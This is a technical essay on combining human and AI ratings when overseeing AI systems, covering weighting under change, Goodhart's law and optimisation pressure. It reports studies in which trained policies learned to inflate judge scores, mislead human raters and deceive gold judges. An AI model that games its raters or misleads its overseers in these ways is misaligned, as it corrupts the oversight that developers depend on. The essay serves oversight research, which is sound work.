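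Average accuracy can hide a change that matters for combining ratings. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues offered unassisted raters a bonus if they were right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, but on those the AI got wrong, where a human can add the most, it rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The evidence for this second change is borderline (p = 0.049), and the researchers made many comparisons.

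### How much old data to keep

The similar judges from earlier had error variances of 1.44 for the human and 1 for the AI. The developer has 200 audited items from before a break and 25 from after it. If the judges swap variances, the human's optimal weight moves from 0.35 to 0.65. The table gives the expected variance above the new optimum for this change and a smaller one, assuming the optimal variance stays at 0.82.

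| Weight used | Optimum moves to 0.65 | Optimum moves to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the 200 old items | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Fitted on all 225 items | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| Fitted on the 25 new items | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Equal weights | 0.033 | 0.004 |

With all 225 items and the larger change, the fitted weight averages about 0.38 because the old items outnumber the new ones by eight to one. The gap between that average and the optimum adds 0.103 to the variance, while estimation error adds only 0.004. With the smaller change, the old items are still useful, and discarding them doubles the loss. Equal weights do especially well in this case because the optimum happens to move towards 0.5. If it had moved to 0.25 instead, their loss would have been 0.093.

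Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that when fitting a regression for forecasting, it can be best to keep some data from before a break, because the reduction in random error may outweigh the bias they add. More of the old data is worth keeping when the break is small or recent. Fitting a combination weight is also a regression, so the same trade-off applies.

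A developer can also blend the old and new weights, as in shrinkage. The best blend gives the old weight a 20% share after the larger change, for a loss of 0.026, and a 63% share after the smaller one, for a loss of 0.012. But choosing the best blend requires knowing how far the optimum moved. The weight fitted on 25 new items has a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to reliably distinguish a move of 0.1 from one of 0.3.

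Pesaran and Timmermann ran into the same difficulty in simulations. Using the estimated date and size of the break to calculate the best amount of old data to include generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. In one case, a small break came after observation 25 of 100, but the estimated date averaged observation 16. An alternative is to average forecasts made from many different lengths of history, which requires no estimate of the break. This did particularly well when breaks were small, and lost only two or three per cent when there was no break.

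The developer in the example could similarly average the weights fitted on the latest 25, 75 and 225 items. The loss would be 0.044 after the larger change and 0.013 after the smaller one. Neither loss is far from that of the better of the two obvious choices, using all the data or only the new items.

Tracking how often the judges disagree is an easy way to look for breaks, but it would miss the larger change in this example, because judges who swap variances disagree as much as before.

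### Why an equal average can survive a break

Forecasters attribute the success of equal weights to location shifts as well as estimation error. A location shift is a sudden change in the average level of a variable. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) study a setup in which two variables drive the outcome and each forecasting model uses only one. A shift in one variable can push the two forecasts in opposite directions, and averaging then cancels much of the error. Estimated weights can also favour a model that did well only because no shift had affected it yet. When a shift does affect it, the combination depends on that model more than an equal average would.

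They tested this by simulating models fitted on 20 observations. Without a shift, the mean squared error was 0.29 with equal weights and 0.27 with estimated weights. After a shift of two standard deviations in one variable, it was 0.37 with equal weights and 0.52 with estimated weights, while the better single model had an error of 4.64.

This case suited averaging because the two models were biased by about 2 in opposite directions. When Hendry and Clements reversed the correlation between the variables, both models erred in the same direction, and the error was 5.38 with equal weights and 4.13 with estimated weights. In the 20 settings with a shift in their table for this type of model, estimated weights did better in 12 and equal weights in seven, with one tie. Equal weights therefore offer some protection against being badly wrong, but they don't generally do better than estimated weights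 after a break.

If a judge's average score has shifted, correcting the shift is better than hoping another judge cancels it. Hendry and Clements illustrate this with data that Bates and Granger had used on the output of British gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965. Mixing two forecasts helped because one tended to be too low and the other too high. Once Hendry and Clements adjusted each forecast for its average past error, no mixture with positive weights beat the better forecast alone.

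Suppose a new version of the AI rater gives every answer one point more than the old one. With the old weights for the similar judges, the combined score becomes 0.65 points too high, which adds 0.42 to the mean squared error. An equal average would still add 0.25. But the developer can run both versions on a few thousand ordinary outputs and subtract the average difference from the new version's ratings. This needs no reference answers, because the true quality of each output is the same for both versions.

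Reweighting can't fix a shift that both judges share. For example, a new model under oversight might invent convincing citations that raise the human and AI scores by the same amount.

### Weights that keep adjusting

A developer who doesn't know when breaks happen can gradually give old evidence less influence. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed methods of this kind in *Structural Change and the Combination of Forecasts* (1987), including one that fits the weights with more emphasis on recent errors. One version uses a forgetting factor, δ, slightly below 1. Each new audited item multiplies the influence of every older item by δ. With δ at 0.98, an item's influence halves after about 34 more audits.

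In a long series of audits, this gives an effective sample of (1 + δ) / (1 − δ) items. The table shows the resulting loss for the similar judges, including after the larger change.

| | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of audited items | 99 | 39 |
| Loss with no change | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Loss 25 audits after the change | 0.056 | 0.031 |
| Loss 100 audits after the change | 0.011 | 0.021 |

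Faster forgetting therefore helps soon after a break but loses more the rest of the time. For comparison, equal weights lose 0.033 both before and after this change.

Qian and colleagues tested a sharper form of forgetting, which drops everything outside a recent window. They simulated a 150-observation series whose behaviour changed after observations 50 and 100, and combined forecasts from six models. The table gives the error of three weighting methods relative to an equal average, so a figure below 1 means the method did better.

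| Data used to set weights | Regression | Bates and Granger's shortcut | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past data | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Latest 40 observations | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Latest 20 observations | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

AFTER moves weight towards the forecasts with the best records, without trying to find the best possible mixture. All three methods did worse than the equal average when they used the full history. Shorter windows helped the shortcut and AFTER, but 20 observations were far too few for regression, which needs more data. Regression's figure of 1.64 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.42.

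Other methods suit particular patterns of change. For gradual drift, *Time-varying forecast combination for high-dimensional data* estimates weights that vary over time. Its method outperformed existing ones in simulations with structural changes. When the task mix changes, weights that depend on the type of task can adjust without refitting. Li, Kang and Li (2021), in *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features*, similarly make the weights depend on measured features of the data, such as recent patterns in a time series. But estimating weights for many types of task requires many more audited items.

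Some changes reverse and later recur. *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* (1994) let the weights switch between regimes and reduced forecast errors in two empirical examples. Elliott and Timmermann inferred the current regime from the data in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching* (2005) and found that their method performed well for a variety of economic variables. In oversight, a contractor might alternate between two teams of raters without telling the developer. If the optimal human weight is 0.35 for the first team and 0.65 for the second, and recent results suggest a 70% chance that the second team is doing the rating, the developer should use a weight of 0.56. This method is less useful for a new AI version, because it may not behave like any earlier version.

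A developer who knows that a change is coming can update the weights before new errors appear. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) updates weights using both the past performance and the expected future behaviour of each model. A developer could likewise use tests of a new AI version to adjust its weight before release.

### A guarantee for changing judges

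The fixed-share algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on when breaks happen. In the version for probabilities, each judge starts with an equal weight, and the combined probability is the weighted average of theirs. After each audited item, the algorithm

1. multiplies each judge's weight by the probability that judge gave to the right answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one
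2. moves a small fraction α of each judge's weight to the other judges.

The second step stops any judge's weight from getting too close to zero. Suppose the AI gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 500 audited items, and the human gives it 0.7. They then swap probabilities. Without sharing, the human's weight falls to about 10⁻²⁹ before the swap and needs another 500 audited items to catch up. With α at 0.01, the human's weight never falls below about 0.07, and it overtakes the AI's 16 items after the swap.

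The guarantee compares the algorithm with someone who knows in advance which judge to follow and when to switch. With two judges, T audited items and k switches, the algorithm's total log loss exceeds that person's by at most

ln 2 + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The bound's three terms account for not knowing the first judge, the times of the switches, or the times when no switch happens. For 1,000 items, one switch and α at 0.001, the bound is 8.6 in total, or less than 0.01 per item. It holds for any order of items because the algorithm in effect averages over every possible schedule of switches.

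The benchmark is the best single judge in each period, not the best mixture of judges. A developer can partly address this limitation by adding the equal average as a third judge, so that the algorithm can fall back on equal weights when they work best. This raises the bound only to 9.7.

All adaptive weights need a steady supply of audited items. If a developer audits 1% of ratings, collecting the 16 audited items in the example takes about 1,600 ratings, many of which will get the wrong weights. Auditing more heavily just after a known change reduces that number, but the audited items should still be a random sample of current work.

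### When equal weights are good insurance

Without new audits, a developer has to choose between the old weight and a simple equal average. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so the old weight is better if the new optimum is closer to it than to 0.5. For the similar judges, the old human weight is 0.35, so equal weights become better once the optimum rises above about 0.43. If the error correlation stays at 0.4, this happens when the human's error variance falls from 1.44 to about 1.2, a modest improvement that could come with practice.

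Equal weights are also attractive if judges are similar and the more accurate one keeps changing. In the example where the optimum moves between 0.35 and 0.65, a fitted weight needs 25 new audited items to match equal weights. If breaks come fewer than 25 audited items apart, refitting from scratch after each one never beats equal weights, even if the developer knows exactly when the breaks happen. Wang and colleagues make the related point in their review that the success of simple averages depends strongly on how unstable the forecasts are and on the ratio of their error variances.

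When one judge is much more accurate than the other and remains so, an outdated weight can still do better than an equal average. For the unequal judges from earlier, the human's error variance was 4 and the AI's was 1, so the human's optimal weight was 0.11. If practice halves the human's variance and the error correlation stays at 0.3, the optimal weight rises to 0.27. The old weight still gives a combined variance of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for an equal average and 1 for the AI alone. The human's variance would have to fall to about 1.8 before an equal average did better than the old weight.

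## How optimization by the overseen policy changes the best weights

Old weights can become wrong when the AI version or the raters change. They can also become wrong when a developer trains a system on the combined rating, because training moves the system's outputs towards whatever the current weights reward. The system being trained is the overseen policy, and optimization pressure is any selection or training that favours outputs with high combined ratings.

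Suppose an AI judge is accurate on ordinary answers but adds two points to any answer with a long list of references, real or invented. If only one answer in 500 has such a list before the policy is trained on the judge's ratings, an audit at that stage will probably miss the flaw. After training, most of the policy's answers may have such a list.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) traces it to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

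| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High ratings are partly luck | The top-rated of 100 answers is worse than its rating suggests |
| Extremal | The rating stops tracking quality far from ordinary outputs | A judge who is reliable on one-page answers can't assess 30-page ones |
| Causal | The rating relies on a feature that goes with quality but doesn't cause it | Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding doesn't make an answer informative |
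| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the rating | The policy writes text that it expects the judge to misread |

The answer-length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), whose experiments used models too weak for adversarial strategies.

### Picking the best of many outputs

Optimization pressure doesn't always change the best weights. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Suppose the answers' true quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The judges are the similar pair from earlier, with normally distributed errors independent of quality.

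The combined score is quality plus an error with variance V(w), so its standard deviation is √(1 + V(w)). The highest of n scores is on average some number of standard deviations above the mean, mₙ, which is 2.5 for 100 answers. Only part of that lead is real, because quality accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + V(w)) of the variance in scores. The expected quality of the chosen answer, relative to the average, is therefore

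mₙ / √(1 + V(w)).

The number of answers affects only mₙ and the weight affects only V(w), so the human weight that minimises V(w), 0.35, is still best whether the developer picks from ten answers or a million. The same weight maximises the correlation between the combined score and quality, which is 1/√(1 + V(w)).

With the optimal weight, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 3.4 points above average but is only 1.86 points better than average. Weighting the human and AI ratings equally would select an answer 1.84 points better than average, and using the AI rating alone would select one 1.77 points better. The gap between the winner's score and its true quality is regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* suggests is the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat. Here the developer can correct for it by multiplying the winner's lead in score by 0.55.

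The same result holds for an idealised form of RLHF, which maximises the average rating minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the resulting policy as

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ),

where r is an output's rating and a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Drift is usually measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the drift is K and everything is normally distributed, average quality rises by √(2K) / √(1 + V(w)). For any given amount of drift, the best weight is again the one that minimises V(w).

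### When rare errors are large

These results depend on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes this strong form, in which further optimization does harm, from a weak form, in which it stops helping.

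A single rare flaw can have a similar effect. Suppose the AI in the similar pair overrates one answer in 1,000 by ten points, and its other errors are slightly smaller than before, so its overall error variance is still 1. The best human weight on ordinary outputs is still 0.35. If the developer uses that weight and picks the highest-rated of ten answers, the winner is on average about 1.14 points better than an ordinary answer, compared with 0.99 if the human judges alone.

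With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that the AI badly overrates at least one. The error adds 6.5 points to that answer's combined score, which is usually enough to get it selected. The expected gain in quality is therefore only about 1.1 points, about the same as with 10 answers. Using the human rating alone would gain 2.1 points, and a human weight of about 0.8 would gain 2.2.

An audit of 200 randomly sampled ordinary answers would probably miss this, because there is an 82% chance that the AI badly overrates none of them. In that case, the AI would look slightly more accurate than it is, and the fitted human weight would typically be about 0.30, even further from 0.8.

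*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining several measures might help, but a weighted average only reduces a large error. Taking the lower of the two scores would remove the error here completely, because the human's score is unaffected. However, if either judge mistakenly gave a good answer a low score, that would become the answer's final score.

Best-of-n selection can make any particular output at most n times as likely, but training has no such limit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates this with a policy that produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. The more acceptable of the two ordinary outputs gets the higher rating, but the rare output gets the highest rating because it triggers a spurious part of the score. If its rating is 0.1 above that of the better ordinary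 output and λ is 0.02, training multiplies its probability relative to that output by e⁵, or about 148, so it goes from about 1/25 as likely to about six times as likely.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed ratings, best-of-n selection avoids the severe failures that training with a drift penalty can cause.

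### A model of inflated ratings

In the cases so far, the policy had its flaws from the start, and optimization only made them more common. A policy can also learn to cause errors in the judges. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how easily a policy can do this. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found that AI judges matched human ratings better than other automatic measures did, yet changes that added no relevant information raised the scores the AI judges gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

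A small model shows how this should affect the weights. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Suppose the policy can add dH points to the human's rating and dA points to the AI's without improving the answer. This costs the policy

dH²/(2gH) + dA²/(2gA),

where gH and gA measure how easy each judge is to fool. The cost could stand for the penalty on drifting from the original model.

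The AI's weight is 1 − w, so each point of inflation in its rating raises the combined score by 1 − w. The policy keeps inflating the rating until another point would lose it more than it gains, which happens when the inflation dA reaches (1 − w)gA. Multiplying this by the AI's weight shows that inflation adds (1 − w)²gA to the combined score.

If every answer were equally easy to inflate, all scores would rise by the same amount and the developer could subtract it. But it is easier to invent a detail about an obscure battle than to fake a sum. If gA varies between answers with variance kA, its contribution to the combined score has variance kA(1 − w)⁴. The same reasoning applies to the human. If the two sources of inflation are independent of each other and of the judges' ordinary errors, the total error variance is

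V(w) + kH·w⁴ + kA(1 − w)⁴.

The table applies this to the similar judges, with k equal to 2 for any judge that the policy can fool.

| Judge the policy can fool | Best human weight | Variance at best weight | At old weight of 0.35 | At equal weights | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| AI | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 3.00 |
| Human | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
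| Both | 0.47 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 3.00 |

Optimization pressure moves weight towards the judge who is harder to fool, whether that is the human or the AI. It also favours spreading weight across both judges, because halving a judge's weight makes the noise from inflating that judge's rating fall to a sixteenth of its previous level. If both judges are equally easy to fool, the best weights move close to equal.

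The effect is larger for the unequal judges. If the policy can fool the AI and kA is 2, the variance rises from 1 to 3 for the AI alone, but only from 1.55 to 1.68 for an equal average. The best human weight rises from 0.11 to 0.37, even though the human's ordinary errors still have four times the variance of the AI's.

If the same tricks work on both judges, reweighting helps less. Suppose both values of k are 2 and the answers whose ratings are easiest to inflate are the same for the human and the AI. The best human weight is then 0.46, almost the same as in the last row of the table, but the variance is 1.34 instead of 1.09.

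### What economists know about measures that people can game

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study a similar problem, in which an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. The worker dislikes risk and decides how to divide effort between tasks, and pay rises linearly with measured performance. Strong rewards for the well-measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so weak rewards or even a fixed wage may be best. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect skills that the tests don't cover.

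Similarly, if both judges of an AI policy check facts but neither notices omissions, heavy training on any mix of their ratings may encourage answers that leave out whatever might be wrong. Changing the judges' weights can't fix this, so the developer has to train less heavily on the ratings or add a judge who notices omissions.

Frankel and Kartik's model is closer to the illustration above. Each person has a "natural action", which the designer wants to learn, and a separate gaming ability. The designer multiplies the observed action by β and adds a constant. People exaggerate in proportion to β times their gaming ability. The designer's mean squared error includes a term in β⁴, for the same reason the illustration has fourth powers.

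In one of their examples, natural action and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the constant corrects for the average exaggeration, the errors are as follows.

| Approach | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on data from before anyone games the rule | 1 | 1 |
| Refit until the rule matches the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the best rule, allowing for people's response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

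The first rule does no better than ignoring the data. Refitting removes most of the error, but the best rule gives the data even less weight than the refitted rule does. A β of 0.68 fits the current data best, so lowering it slightly makes the fit only negligibly worse, and it also reduces gaming, which gives the designer better data. The designer has to commit to the lower value, because refitting to the resulting data would raise β to 0.74.

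Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight β is always below any positive value at which refitting settles. They assume linear rules and pure gaming, which does nothing to improve what the designer cares about. The best β can still be above 1. If people with low natural actions tend to game more, exaggeration brings good and bad cases closer together, and the designer may need a larger β to separate them.

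The illustration behaves similarly. Suppose the policy can fool only the AI, kA is 2, and the developer repeatedly trains the policy, audits the new outputs and refits the weight. The human's weight goes from 0.35 to 0.59, then to 0.47 and 0.53, and eventually settles at 0.51. The best weight is 0.57, but using 0.51 raises the variance only from 0.96 to 0.97. With fewer than about 70 fresh audited items, random error in the estimated weight would matter more than this difference.

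Machine learning researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction, because the prediction changes what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better once the data have changed in response to it. They show that repeated refitting settles at a stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the model. In the illustration, refitting settles only if kA is below about 14. With kA at 20, the human's weight eventually alternates between 0.50 and 0.85. Moving only halfway to each newly fitted weight would stop the alternation.

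*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this kind of model to several features, each of which people can distort at a quadratic cost. In the case most like oversight, the decision-maker commits to the weights in advance. If the features' errors are uncorrelated, every feature gets a positive weight, and a feature gets more weight if it is more accurate or if people differ less in their ability to distort it.

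For example, suppose two features each equal quality plus an error, and quality and both errors have a variance of 1. Without distortion, each feature should get a weight of 0.33. If the ability to distort each feature also has a variance of 1, Ball's equations give each a weight of 0.31. If the standard deviation of that ability doubles for the second feature, the weights become 0.33 and 0.26. These weights add up to less than one, which reduces the incentive to distort either feature.

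Ball also shows that choosing linear weights at random doesn't help if people care only about their expected score. They respond to the average weights, and the randomness just adds noise.

Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Feature Selection* that dropping a judge that is easy to fool is often a mistake. They study Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which private insurers receive larger payments for patients with more serious diagnoses. This gives insurers a reason to report more diagnoses, and one proposal would exclude the ten groups of diagnoses most responsible for the excess.

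Kaur and colleagues tested alternatives on simulated data based on real patterns of illness and reporting. Their method chose which diagnoses to keep and shrank their weights. A version that kept 25 of 30 diagnoses had about 40% less error after manipulation than one that only shrank the weights, and it also did better than the proposed exclusions. It kept diagnoses from all six excluded groups that appeared in the data. In their theory, dropping a feature makes sense when a similar one is harder to manipulate. By the same logic, a developer with two AI raters that give nearly the same ratings should consider dropping the one that is easier to fool.

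The main model assumes that everyone faces the same known costs of manipulation, so manipulation shifts every score by a predictable amount that the decision-maker can subtract. Lower weights become useful when these costs are uncertain. In one example, subtracting the best guess of the shift gives a worst-case added error of 1, while halving the weight without subtracting anything gives 0.64.

### How far a trained policy resembles a strategic agent

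Idealised training can have the same effect on a language model as weighing the cost of each trick might have on an insurer, although the model makes no such calculation. Suppose the policy's ordinary outputs inflate the AI's rating by amounts that are normally distributed with variance s² and unrelated to quality or other errors. Under the exponential formula for RLHF, training raises the average inflation by (1 − w)s²/λ. This increase is proportional to the AI's weight, as in the illustration, with gA equal to s²/λ.

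Many real tricks are all or nothing, however, and the quadratic model describes them badly. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the AI add three points, and λ is 0.25. The same formula gives the share of answers that contain the phrase after training:

| AI's weight | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 1% |

A moderate change in the weight can therefore make a trick dominate or almost disappear. In real training, the policy also finds tricks gradually, so an early audit may give no warning of later ones.

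A policy can raise its ratings by becoming more accurate, for example by learning to check its sources. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) models a similar case, in which people's efforts to get a better score can also improve the outcome that the score predicts. A developer may therefore want to give extra weight to a judge whose ratings are easy to raise, if the easiest way to raise them is to write better answers. Shavit and colleagues' algorithms learn which efforts improve outcomes by trying a sequence of rules and observing the responses. A developer could do the same by training copies of a policy with different weights on the judges and auditing what each copy produces.

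A developer can also use different weights for different topics, whereas some decision-makers must apply the same rule to different groups of people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies such a rule when one group can manipulate its features more easily than the other. The best single rule wrongly accepts some members of that group and wrongly rejects some members of the other. Similarly, a developer who uses one set of weights and one cut-off for all topics could accept bad answers where claims are hard to check and reject good ones where they are easy to check. Separate weights would help, but each set needs its own audited items.

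Changing the weights during training lets the developer respond to new tricks, but the policy may keep habits it learned under the old weights. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In some cases, hiding the rule increases the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the influence of each past rule relative to the next one. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about 10.

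These results are only loosely comparable to training, because they concern yes-or-no decisions about a sequence of different people. But a policy trained first with a heavy weight on the AI's ratings may keep tailoring its outputs to them after the developer lowers that weight, especially if doing so barely reduces its score under the new weights. Restarting from the original model after each change would remove those habits but require repeating the training.

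## What training experiments show about human, AI and combined judges

If training shifts the best weights towards the judge harder to fool, developers need to know which judge that is. Researchers have trained many policies against AI judges, and a few against stand-ins for human approval, then checked the outputs with a more trustworthy measure. They have also tested combinations of AI judges this way, but hardly any of a human and an AI.

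### Ratings that rise while quality falls

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict its labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored its outputs with the gold model.

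The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell, which the researchers called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score for best-of-n selection was close to

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

d(α − β log d).

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers raises quality by 1 point, while picking the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75.

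Larger reward models gave better results, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less but did not overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the number of preference labels, so the original curves are little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

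### AI judges

More recent experiments use a language model as the judge and, where possible, an answer key as the measure of truth. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on maths problems against AI judges that saw no reference answers. The judges approved more and more answers, but accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). With only 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy.

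Accuracy can also collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), it improved strongly at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing.

A gold score that never falls doesn't prove that a policy's outputs are good, because the policy may have learned to mislead the gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Policies trained against judges that scored answers immediately showed the familiar fall in gold scores. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first earned very high gold scores, but did so with outputs that misled the gold judge. One of these policies, based on a model with only 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing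 benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

An ordinary audit would have revealed little of the difference between the two kinds of judge, because after fine-tuning their levels of agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers were much closer.

A judge's false rejections can also do damage. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict AI judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, one of the trained models then refused to give 98% of the former capitals it had previously been able to name. When Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. Wrong approvals of single answers, by contrast, hardly affected answers to new questions. The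 loss of this category did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

### Human judges

The main evidence on humans comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The raters didn't know which outputs came from before RLHF and which came from after. The language models had been trained on proxies for human approval rather than on these raters' judgments. For reading, the proxy was a reward model trained on other people's judgments, and for programming it was a pair of simple tests.

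| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate. In the first row, the raters' final accuracy was worse than chance. On programs, their accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%, which cuts the weight of a vote from 0.79 to 0.17 under the log-odds formula. A developer who kept the old weight would give these raters more than four times the influence their accuracy justified.

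Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the row, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness instead, the policies' mistakes misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this evidence applies to normal RLHF. They found that the code cut the passages so short that the policy could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the reading questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so the policy could learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general-preference version and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that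 the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators face it too.

The critique makes it doubtful that well-run RLHF has effects this large, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that a policy rewarded for sounding right can mislead people who are trying hard. The programming result seems more reliable, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Time pressure probably mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether raters with more time would have been misled less.

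### Are humans harder to fool?

Jain and colleagues suggest that humans "might also be more adversarially robust in general", and that a human-AI team may resist a policy that targets one member's weaknesses. They argue for both claims but do not test them.

Two direct comparisons instead favor AI judges. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a model learned to write grant abstracts that a judge could not tell from real ones. Its abstracts fooled biomedical experts 55% of the time, up from 44% before training, and fooled AI judges less often. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), models learned to imitate the users of online services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the real user's message at least as accurately as a human majority in most conditions. But imitation was the goal in both cases, so fooling a judge did not mean getting approval for bad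 work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more favourable to humans. It found that AI judges did little better than chance at matching human labels on outputs from adversarial attacks. But human labels were the reference, so the comparison could not reveal human mistakes.

No study has trained policies against human and AI judges under the same conditions to see which are misled first. The experiments so far suggest that whichever judge supplies the reward tends to be misled, and that judges who took no part in training sometimes are too. As Wen and colleagues point out, a policy learns directly from a reward model's scores but not from the ratings of the people who check it later. This practical difference may be the humans' main protection, because the policy can mislead them only if it learns something that also works on them. The protection weakens as reward models get better at imitating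 people.

### Averages, minimums and disagreement penalties

If one judge may fail, the developer can combine scores in a way that penalizes disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the average score of five reward models with two more cautious rules, one that used the lowest score and one that subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The table applies these rules to scores from a human and an AI, subtracting half the variance in the last rule.

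| Answer | Human | AI | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges are right | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the AI overrates it | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Both judges overrate it | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average ranks the second answer above the first, and the cautious rules don't. All three rules put the last answer on top.

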